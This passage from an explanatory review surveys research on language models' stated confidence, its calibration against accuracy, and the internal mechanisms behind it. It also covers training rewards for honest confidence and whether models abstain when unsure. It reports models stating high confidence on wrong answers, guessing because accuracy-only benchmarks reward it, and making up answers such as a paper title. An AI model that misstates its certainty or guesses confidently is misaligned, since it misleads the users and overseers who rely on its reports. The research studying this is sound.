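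When Lin and colleagues used labels instead of numbers, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than "lowest" and "highest". The network could evidently learn to use almost any token as a confidence level.

Tian and colleagues compared chat models' stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, without training the models further. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated. On trivia, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.078 using agreement and 0.024 using stated confidence. On questions about common misconceptions, the errors were 0.445 and 0.350, and asking for four guesses lowered the error for stated confidence to 0.198.

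Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less favourable results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. Most stated confidence scores were multiples of five between 80 and 100%, and they suggest this pattern imitates how people talk about confidence. GPT-4's average AUROC was only 0.627. When it reasoned through school mathematics problems, it gave every answer 100% confidence and got 93.6% right, so its ECE was just 0.064 even though its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, using agreement among five samples raised the average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730.

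The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When Xiong and colleagues also tried the several-guesses prompt on GPT-3.5, its stated confidence was about as well calibrated as agreement (an ECE of 0.178 against 0.187) but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.652 against 0.730). Their tasks also included more reasoning than the other study's, and the largest gain from agreement came in school mathematics, where AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927.

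### Same answers, different winner

Kim and Kang measured the probabilities of the same answers after different prompts and also recorded the confidence that the models stated for those answers. Here are the averages over their 20 combinations of model and dataset.

| Measure | Stated confidence | Answer probability, bare question | Answer probability, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
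| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

For the same answers, a researcher would conclude that stated confidence discriminates better than the model's probabilities if they used the bare question, but worse if they used the original prompt.

The average ECE hides a similar effect because the changes went in both directions. In a typical combination, the prompt change moved the ECE gap between the two kinds of confidence by 0.287, nearly as much as the 0.304 gap after the bare question. Changing the prompt reversed which kind was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only reversals that were statistically clear in both conditions. There were also 8 clear reversals in AUROC.

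The rule for marking answers also matters. Requiring an exact match to the reference answer changed the ECE gap by 0.181 with the bare question, but by only 0.005 with the original prompt. A stricter rule lowers accuracy, which moves accuracy closer to a probability that was too low but further from one that was too high.

Kim and Kang's results show how easily such studies can disagree. They don't settle which of the 2023 studies was right, because Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probabilities, while the 2023 studies compared it mainly with agreement between samples.

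The researchers also inserted answers they had chosen into the model's reply and had it write only the probability. On trivia questions, the model gave the standard form of a right answer 0.114 more confidence than an accepted alternative form. It gave right answers only 0.056 more confidence than wrong answers taken from another model, and in 22% of pairs it gave the wrong answer more. When the model had originally answered wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the right one. Stated confidence seems to depend partly on how closely an answer resembles what the model would have written.

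### How a model arrives at the number

If a model simply converted the probability of its answer into words, the two numbers would differ only through errors in the conversion. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found a more complicated process in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. It has three steps:

1. The line break after the answer collects information from the answer's tokens, mostly in layers 21 to 25.
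2. Later layers carry this information to the colon after which the model will write its confidence.
3. The activations at the colon determine the confidence label.

To test this, the researchers copied the activations at the line break from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had much less effect, so the activations carried information about confidence and not only about the content of the answer. Steering at the line break also raised or lowered the stated confidence, while steering at the token just before the answer did not.

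Kumaran and colleagues then used probes to compare these activations with the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The activations explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that the probabilities didn't. Stated confidence can therefore differ from answer probability because it also depends on other information.

The researchers call this a richer evaluation of the answer, but it may not be a more accurate one. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, and the additional information could include the superficial features that influenced Kim and Kang's models. When the researchers corrupted the answer and then restored the line break's activations, only part of the original confidence returned, so the model probably has other ways of producing the number.

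### An accuracy signal that the number leaves out

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for information about a model's accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. They had models answer each question 50 times and recorded how often the answers were right. They then trained a linear probe to predict this rate from the activations at the end of the question, before the model started answering. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe accounted for 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, even though the prompt didn't mention confidence.

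A second probe accounted for 85% of the variation in the model's stated chance of solving a problem, which it was asked to give without solving the problem. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the activations, and the cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so they were almost at right angles.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its likely accuracy separately from the confidence it will state. The near-zero cosine between the probes supports this, but the two quantities could still be correlated. The height and weight axes of a graph are at right angles, yet taller people tend to weigh more. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the cosine shows only that the probes share no obvious direction.

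The relation changed when the prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar calculated directions from the difference between high and low cases, and found a cosine of up to +0.26 between them when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination". However, their printed prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The effect may therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem and not from the reasoning itself.

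They then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated number:

1. The probe estimates the model's chance of answering a question correctly.
2. The researchers measure, on separate questions, how far each strength of steering moves the stated confidence.
3. For each new question, they choose the strength that should make the stated confidence equal the probe's estimate.
4. The model rates its confidence with that steering applied, and solves the problem in a separate run without it.

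The table shows ECE on a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before steering | After steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0-fold |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6-fold |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4-fold |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but the figures in their table range from 3.4 to 10.6. They call the original error "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit", and the large improvement supports this by showing that the activations contain enough information for a much better report.

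The researchers trained the probe on thousands of graded answers and then forced the model's output to match the probe's estimate. They could have printed that estimate directly, and it might have been just as well calibrated. The result shows that an outside observer can extract the information, but leaves open whether the model could use it without help.

### Rewarding an honest number

A more direct approach is to train the model to report its chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* starts from the usual reward for right answers and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, as in the Brier score. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

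$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the average reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. For p = 0.7, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 95% gives about 0.43.

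If an answer has probability p of being right, reporting that confidence honestly earns p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties that favour honesty don't have this effect. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest 50% answer earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, so the model could gain by giving answers it is sure are wrong.

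The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. They compared it with the same model trained only for correct answers. The table also includes six datasets that they hadn't used for training.

| Training and source of confidence | ECE, trained subject | AUROC, trained subject | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
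|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers only, answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Right answers and honest confidence, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on the trained subject was almost the same with both rewards, at 63.0% and 62.1%. Before the honesty reward, the answer probability carried information about which answers were right, but the stated number did not. Afterwards, the stated number distinguished right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the answer probability on the trained subject, and better on the others. The expected calibration error on unfamiliar subjects was still large, at 0.21.

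Later methods extend the approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the squared-error penalty too, but also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

### The habit of high numbers

The derivation shows which stated confidence earns the most reward, but training won't necessarily find it. Reinforcement learning makes responses the model already produces more or less likely, and reasoning models rarely state low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also came with high stated confidence.

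They show why this habit persists. Let π_i be the probability that the model writes confidence value i, u_i the average reward for writing it, and J the model's average reward over all values. The gradient that changes the score of value i is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where η_i is the score before softmax. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes either 0.95 or 0.30. If it writes 0.30 half the time, the gradient towards 0.30 is about 0.106. If it writes 0.30 only 1% of the time, the gradient is about 0.004, or 25 times smaller, although 0.30 is just as clearly the better report.

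When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, its stated confidence stayed concentrated on a few high values. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. Across all 50 responses, the targets average 0.6, the success rate. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model also trains on stating low confidence. It learns confidence from all the responses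 but reasoning only from the right ones.

The table gives averages over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other subjects. The training questions were all mathematical.

| Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
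| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reward for honest confidence | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then reward for honest confidence | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The combination did best in every column. Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC didn't rise during training with the honesty reward alone, yet the finished model discriminated much better than the original in both groups of tests. The model's habit of stating high confidence seems to limit the reward's effect without eliminating it.

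### Does the training reveal an estimate or teach a new skill?

Training could teach a model to express an estimate it already has, or to form a new one. Lin and colleagues favoured the first explanation because GPT-3 became almost as well calibrated from 50 examples in its prompt as from training on thousands. Fifty examples seem too few to teach it from scratch which sums it gets wrong.

They also tested whether GPT-3 had merely learned simple rules, such as giving lower confidence to sums with longer numbers. A formula based on such rules did clearly worse than the stated confidence on multiplication and division, with a Brier score of 0.177 against 0.127. But it did almost as well on questions with several right answers, at 0.297 against 0.290, so simple rules could account for much of GPT-3's performance there.

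In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals before and after training it with a reward for stated confidence equivalent to the one in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Training lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Across five benchmarks, the share of wrong answers to which the model gave a confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%.

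Training left the geometry of the activations where the model writes its confidence almost unchanged in every layer, and it changed the model's predictions mainly at the confidence digit itself. Guo, Gu and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a structure that was already there. The results fit this conclusion, but similar geometry doesn't prove it, because a small change in the activations can carry new information.

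They also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer cost 2 points without the marker and nothing with it. Writing the marker therefore pays when

$$3.5p>5p-2(1-p)$$

which means when the chance of being right is below about 57%. This training changed the activations much more, particularly in the later layers, and the researchers think it created a new internal state for signalling. The share of wrong answers accompanied by the marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%.

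Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%. Much of that gain could be because more responses ended with an answer in the required format (99.9%, up from 58.9%).

*Beyond Binary Rewards* provides some evidence that training a model to be honest does more than expose an estimate it already had. A linear probe on the final layer of the model trained only for right answers had an AUROC of 0.55 on the trained subject, compared with 0.69 for the confidence stated by the model trained to be honest. If the estimate already existed, we might expect the probe to detect it too. But the estimate could be clearer in an earlier layer, as it was in Miao and Ungar's models. The honest model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, and writing it may produce information that no single layer contained beforehand.

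Unfamiliar subjects offer a better test, because an estimate the model already had should help there too. After CalibSFT alone, Wang and colleagues' model had a much lower ECE outside mathematics, but its AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. It had learned to state lower confidence without getting better at identifying wrong answers. Reinforcement learning for honest confidence raised AUROC on unfamiliar subjects in both studies, which suggests it taught the models to use information they could already compute.

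## Does a model act on its own uncertainty?

A model could have a good estimate of its chance of being right and still answer every question the same way. On the functional reading, the estimate has to change what the model does. Abstention (declining to answer) is the easiest such behaviour to study, because researchers can check how often a model declines and on which questions.

### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

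In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. Their experiment had four phases:

1. The model picks an answer and can't abstain. The researchers record the probability of the chosen answer after temperature scaling, fitted on another 1,000 questions. In a separate run, the model sees its answer again and picks one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
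2. The same questions come with a fifth option, which is to abstain. The prompt warns that some questions may have no right answer, although all of them do.
3. The researchers repeat the abstention task on 500 questions while steering the model's activations.
4. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than T% confident, with T running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

The confidence figures come from a run in which the models could not abstain, so the figures can't reflect a decision to abstain. Most of the models also had to reply with a single number, so they could not reason in writing.

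The researchers tested four models but could steer activations only in Gemma. They dropped a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results describe models that use the option to abstain.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Share declined | Accuracy of the answers it gave | Confidence at which it declined half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
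| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

(The fourth column follows from the reported shares of right and wrong answers. The paper prints 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen, which don't match those shares.)

Every model was more accurate on the questions it answered, but the gains were modest. GPT-4o declined more than half the questions and gained about five percentage points in accuracy. If it had declined only the questions it would have gotten wrong, it would have declined 36% and been right on all the rest.

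### What predicts a refusal

To find out what the refusals depended on, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{abstain})=\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_C C+\beta_D D)$$

C is the confidence from the run without an abstention option, D measures how easy the question is, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. In GPT-4o, raising C by 0.1 lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

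They compared confidence with three rival explanations. The model might decline questions because they are hard, so they ran GPT-4o on each question 20 times, with the answers in different positions, and used its success rate as D. It might decline questions on obscure topics, so they measured how closely each question matched text from Wikipedia. Or it might react to the wording or subject, which they summarised with ten numbers derived from a sentence-embedding model. With confidence and all three rivals in the formula, confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of the largest rival.

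The success rate is the most interesting alternative predictor because it comes from GPT-4o itself. Confidence in a single run predicted refusals much better than the success rate over 20 runs did. GPT-4o seems to decline more when it is unsure in that run than when it is generally bad at the question.

The other controls are imprecise. The ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the sentence embeddings, and the Wikipedia search failed for 320 of the 1,000 questions, which then scored zero. A noisy measure of a real cause predicts less well than a precise one, so some of confidence's lead may come from better measurement. Confidence also left a lot unexplained. It scored 0.106 alone, and the full set of predictors scored 0.139, on a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the same abstention rate for every question.

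The 77% threshold for GPT-4o is the confidence at which the formula gives a 50% chance of abstaining, and it depends on which formula you use. The formula with all the controls gives about 77% for an average question. The formula with confidence alone has coefficients of 2.746 and −4.871, which put the threshold at 2.746 / 4.871, or 56%. The change from answering to abstaining is also gradual, so neither figure marks a sharp boundary.

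### Does steering show that confidence causes abstention?

Confidence and refusals could go together without one causing the other. To test for a cause, Kumaran and colleagues built a steering vector for Gemma 3 27B. For each question that Gemma had answered correctly in the second phase, they computed the margin

$$m=\max_{i\le 4} C_i-C_{\text{abstain}}$$

which is the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They took 25 questions with a large margin and 25 with a small one, and subtracted the average activations of the small-margin group from those of the large-margin group. Adding this vector should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma less so.

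Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40.

The researchers then used *mediation analysis*, which divides an effect among the intermediate quantities it passes through. They attributed 67.1% of steering's effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turned a given confidence into a decision. They concluded that steering works mainly by changing confidence.

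The change in behaviour is large and clearly real, but this interpretation of it is flawed because the mediator is nearly the same thing as the outcome. The shift is measured as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstention probability, which equals the change in the margin m. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when m was negative. Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25. On a question with those probabilities, the margin is 0.12, and Gemma abstains if steering lowers it by more than that. A large share of the effect was therefore bound to pass through the mediator.

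The vector has a related weakness. The two groups differed in the probability of abstaining (0.12 and 0.27) as well as the probability of the best answer (0.64 and 0.29). A vector that only made Gemma less likely to choose option 5 could produce the same swing without representing Gemma's chance of being right. But the vector isn't a simple contrast between writing "5" and writing another number, because Gemma had answered all 50 questions and the chosen option numbers were roughly balanced.

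When steering left Gemma answering only 33.5% of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were right, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93%. Gemma would therefore have got the extra questions it refused right nearly as often as the ones it still answered. This is a further hint that steering pushed Gemma towards refusing in general.

So the steering shows that something in these layers strongly affects whether Gemma abstains. A better test of whether it is confidence would use a steering vector from the first phase, when the model couldn't abstain.

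### Following an instructed threshold

The fourth phase doesn't depend on the steering vector, because the researchers changed only the threshold in the prompt. GPT-4o mostly declined the questions on which its confidence had been low, whereas a model that reacted only to the cautious tone of a high threshold might decline more questions of every kind. Adding that confidence to a formula that contained only the threshold raised the formula's score from 0.105 to 0.241, on the same scale as before.

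For each model, the fitted formula gives the instructed threshold T* at which it would abstain half the time. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty,

$$T^*\approx a\,C+b$$

where a is the weight the model puts on its confidence relative to the instruction, and b is a general bias. A model that followed the instruction literally, and whose confidence matched the researchers' figure, would have a = 1 and b = 0.

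| Model | Weight on confidence (a) | Threshold at which it declines half the time when 80% confident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% |

Following the instruction literally would give 80% in the last column. All four models were more cautious than that, and only DeepSeek came close. But the confidence in the table is a temperature-scaled probability that the researchers computed from outside the model. If the model relies on a different estimate, a gap could reflect the difference between the two estimates rather than caution.

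Gemma also abstained less spontaneously than the other models. With the original prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. With that prompt, adding confidence to the threshold raised the score only slightly, from 0.342 to 0.368.

Together, the phases without steering provide good evidence that abstention follows something closely related to confidence in four models from different developers. The threshold was varied experimentally, but confidence was only measured, so an unmeasured property of a question, such as a name the model recognises, could separately raise confidence and lower abstention.

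### Stated confidence predicts refusals too

The confidence labels from the first phase predicted accuracy poorly. Their AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.53 to 0.60, depending on the model, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the temperature-scaled probabilities. Yet in all four models, the labels and the probabilities each improved the prediction of refusals when added to a formula that already contained the other. A model's refusals evidently depend on more than the probabilities of the answers.

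Kumaran and colleagues looked for this extra information in Gemma's activations just before it answered in the first phase. A probe of these activations accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in the scaled probabilities. The activations also helped predict later refusals after the researchers controlled for both measures. They didn't reveal hidden knowledge of the right answers, since a probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59.

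A follow-up, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked what stated confidence measures if it is so weakly related to accuracy. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw the answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". For each model and set of questions, Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted the choice with how well it predicted correctness:

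$$\Delta=\text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across eight models, four of which reasoned before answering, Δ for stated confidence averaged 0.16. In the models that did not reason first, Δ for answer probabilities averaged 0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A positive Δ is unsurprising on its own. If a model declines whenever its stated confidence would be below 60%, stated confidence predicts refusals perfectly, however badly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that answer probabilities could account for. In the models without reasoning, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for refusals and 0.49 for correctness, where 0.5 is chance. Kumaran interprets this as evidence that stated confidence contains a separate signal of readiness to commit to an answer, and argues that if it were only a noisy estimate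 of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither refusals nor correctness.

If a model's decision depends on a noisy estimate of correctness, the noise affects the decision too. Someone who is wrongly sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so confidently and bet on it. Their misplaced confidence predicts the bet but not the truth, and we would still call it confidence. The results therefore fit either a readiness signal or an ordinary estimate of correctness that is often mistaken. Kumaran accepts that a poorly calibrated estimate can still count as confidence.

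Either way, the model's reports and its behaviour have something in common. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after an answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain, although the model had not yet seen any mention of abstaining. A similar probe for whether the answer was correct reached 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROC was only 0.68 for abstaining and 0.53 for correctness.

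The follow-up also comes closer to the steering test that the earlier study lacked. Kumaran built a vector from the difference between answers with high and low stated confidence, using activations from before the abstention prompt, and removed the component it shared with a similar vector for answer probability. Steering the model towards low confidence with the remaining vector made it abstain more. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. A vector for answer probability, with the shared component removed, also changed the abstention rate.

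This is better evidence of a causal role because the vector came from a task with no option to abstain, but it covers only one model and one kind of decision.

### Recognising a name

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced one reason Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer some questions. They found features that lead the model to say it can't answer, and these are active by default when a user asks a question. "Known answer" features, which respond to familiar names and facts, suppress these default features. The model therefore names a sport when asked what Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for the invented person, the model made up an answer.

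Under this mechanism, the model refuses by default unless it recognises the name, and the intervention shows that its behaviour depends on the mechanism. However, when asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of one he didn't write. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the familiar name suppressed the refusal even though the model lacked the specific fact.

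This kind of familiarity could be the unmeasured property that might explain the abstention results. A model relying on it would decline many questions it can't answer, but it would predictably try to answer obscure questions about famous people even when it doesn't know the answer.

### Neurons that flatten the output

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a different mechanism, *entropy neurons*, which change how widely a model spreads its probability across possible next tokens but hardly affect which token is most likely.

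These neurons write into directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores, so they add little to any token's score. They work through the normalisation step just before that matrix, which rescales the final vector to a roughly standard length. If the useful part of the vector has length u and an entropy neuron adds a part of length n at right angles to it, normalisation multiplies the useful part by a factor proportional to

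$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{u^2+n^2}}$$

With u = 1 and n = 1.73, the useful part shrinks to half the size it would otherwise be, and so do all the scores. This has the same effect as doubling the temperature, but the network does it itself, separately for each token.

Entropy neurons show that a model can adjust its confidence separately from its choice of answer. This helps with next-token prediction, which penalises confident errors heavily. Acting on doubt requires much more than this, because if a program always picks the most probable token, flattening the probabilities doesn't change the output a user sees.

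### Tests that don't ask for a report

A model trained on human text may have learned which kinds of questions people decline to answer. Some researchers therefore use games in which a model does well only if it uses information about itself. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Christopher Ackerman let models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. A model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong should pass those on. In another game, the model had to change an answer it had supposedly given earlier but couldn't see, so it had to predict what it would have said.

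Ackerman found increasing evidence of both abilities in leading models released since early 2024, but the abilities were coarse and depended on the context. This agrees with the abstention results, in which Kumaran found that the four reasoning models declined wrong answers more often than right ones on every set of questions, by 5 to 26 percentage points. The models used some information about their own errors but missed many of them.

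### Why models still guess

A model may have little incentive to act on its uncertainty, even when it can. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that both next-word prediction and the usual tests reward unwarranted guessing.

The part about prediction concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. A proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* starts from the Good–Turing estimate from statistics. In a random sample, the share of examples that appear exactly once estimates the chance that the next example will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in a training text appear only once, about a fifth of future ones drawn the same way will belong to people the text never mentioned. A model can't work out those birthdays from other people's,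 so if it has to give a date, it can only guess.

The part about tests is simple arithmetic. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer costs c points and declining scores 0. With a chance p of being right, a guess earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is more than declining earns when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

Most tests that report only accuracy have no penalty for wrong answers (c = 0), so any guess that might be right raises the expected score. With a penalty of 1, guessing helps only if the chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is above 75%. If developers train and select models for accuracy alone, they reward models for answering even when their confidence is low.

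AA-Omniscience is a test that does penalise wrong guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 for the current version. Its net score gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also defines a *hallucination rate*:

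$$H=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. It varies greatly among leading models. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the test's page.

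| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The models with the highest hallucination rates aren't the least accurate. GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy to Claude Fable 5.2, which answers 79% of the questions correctly and has the highest net score, 67. The difference between those two figures means that Fable answers about 12% of all questions wrong. Those wrong answers are about 57% of the 21% it fails to answer correctly, and this share is its hallucination rate. Fable will rarely give a false answer to a random question from the test, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not.

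A low rate doesn't prove that a model can identify the questions it would get wrong, either. A model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right has a hallucination rate of 100%. If it instead declined half the questions at random, it would have 30 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 50 refusals, and the rate would fall to 29% even though the model was no better at identifying which questions it can answer. The net score would reveal this, because it would fall from 20 to 10, whereas declining exactly the 40 questions it got wrong would raise it to 60. The third-lowest rate on the test's page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that may just decline many questions.

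The rates can also change quickly between versions of a model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest rise in accuracy. That looks more like a change in willingness to answer than a gain in knowledge. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions from the test that had become too easy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have become worse since September.

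Scoring rules that discourage guessing can create odd incentives, such as penalizing an extra correct answer. Artificial Analysis counts accuracy for 10% of its overall Intelligence Index and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%, where the hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus declined questions. A model that gets 79 out of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9 earns 0.1 × 0.79 + 0.05 × (1 − 12/21), or 0.1004, from these two parts. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, to 12/20, and the total falls slightly to 0.1000. The plain net score avoids this problem because an extra right answer always raises it.

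## Does a language model have degrees of belief?

Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a *credence*. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that it will rain is fairly sure it will, and that credence, together with a dislike of getting wet, explains why they take an umbrella. The abstention experiments suggest that something in a language model similarly helps explain why the model declines a question. Whether it is a credence depends on both what credences are and how the network works.

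Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about researchers who describe a model as, say, 75% confident:

1. The researchers generally mean it literally.
2. Models plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
3. Even if models have credences, the usual measurements may not track them, so the published figures may generally be wrong.

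For the first claim, Keeling and Street consider two ways in which talk of a model's confidence could be shorthand. It could refer to next-token probabilities, but researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of propositions, not only those about which token comes next. It could also refer to any number useful for flagging doubtful answers, whatever goes on inside the model. Keeling and Street reply that many researchers say they want *honest* models, which report their own confidence accurately. Lin and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, warned that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual", a warning that makes sense only if having confidence differs from imitating it.

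This argument is about what researchers intend, and some may not intend to attribute degrees of belief to a model. An engineer can use a model's answer probabilities to decide which answers to check without having any view about whether the model has beliefs.

### Who directed *Fight Club*?

Keeling and Street test three measures of a model's degree of belief on the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The measures are the model's stated confidence, the agreement across its sampled answers, and the probability it assigns to "True" when asked to judge the statement.

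Keeling and Street object that a sampling program picks the reported confidence at random from several numbers the model might have given, so a single report can't directly reveal a credence. This objection is fairly weak, because a kitchen scale whose readings vary slightly still measures weight. Keeling and Street allow that if 100 reports cluster around 95%, the model's credence may plausibly be near 95%, and they point out that people's reports vary too.

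A more serious problem with repeated sampling is that the result depends on sampling settings the user can change. Suppose a model gives "Fincher" a probability of 0.75 and "Tarantino" 0.25 at a temperature of 1, treating each name as a single token. The last row of the table uses *top-p sampling*, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a chosen limit.

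| Sampling settings | Share of answers naming Fincher |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 90% |
| Temperature 1 | 75% |
| Temperature 2 | 63% |
| Temperature 1, top-p limit of 0.7 | 100% |

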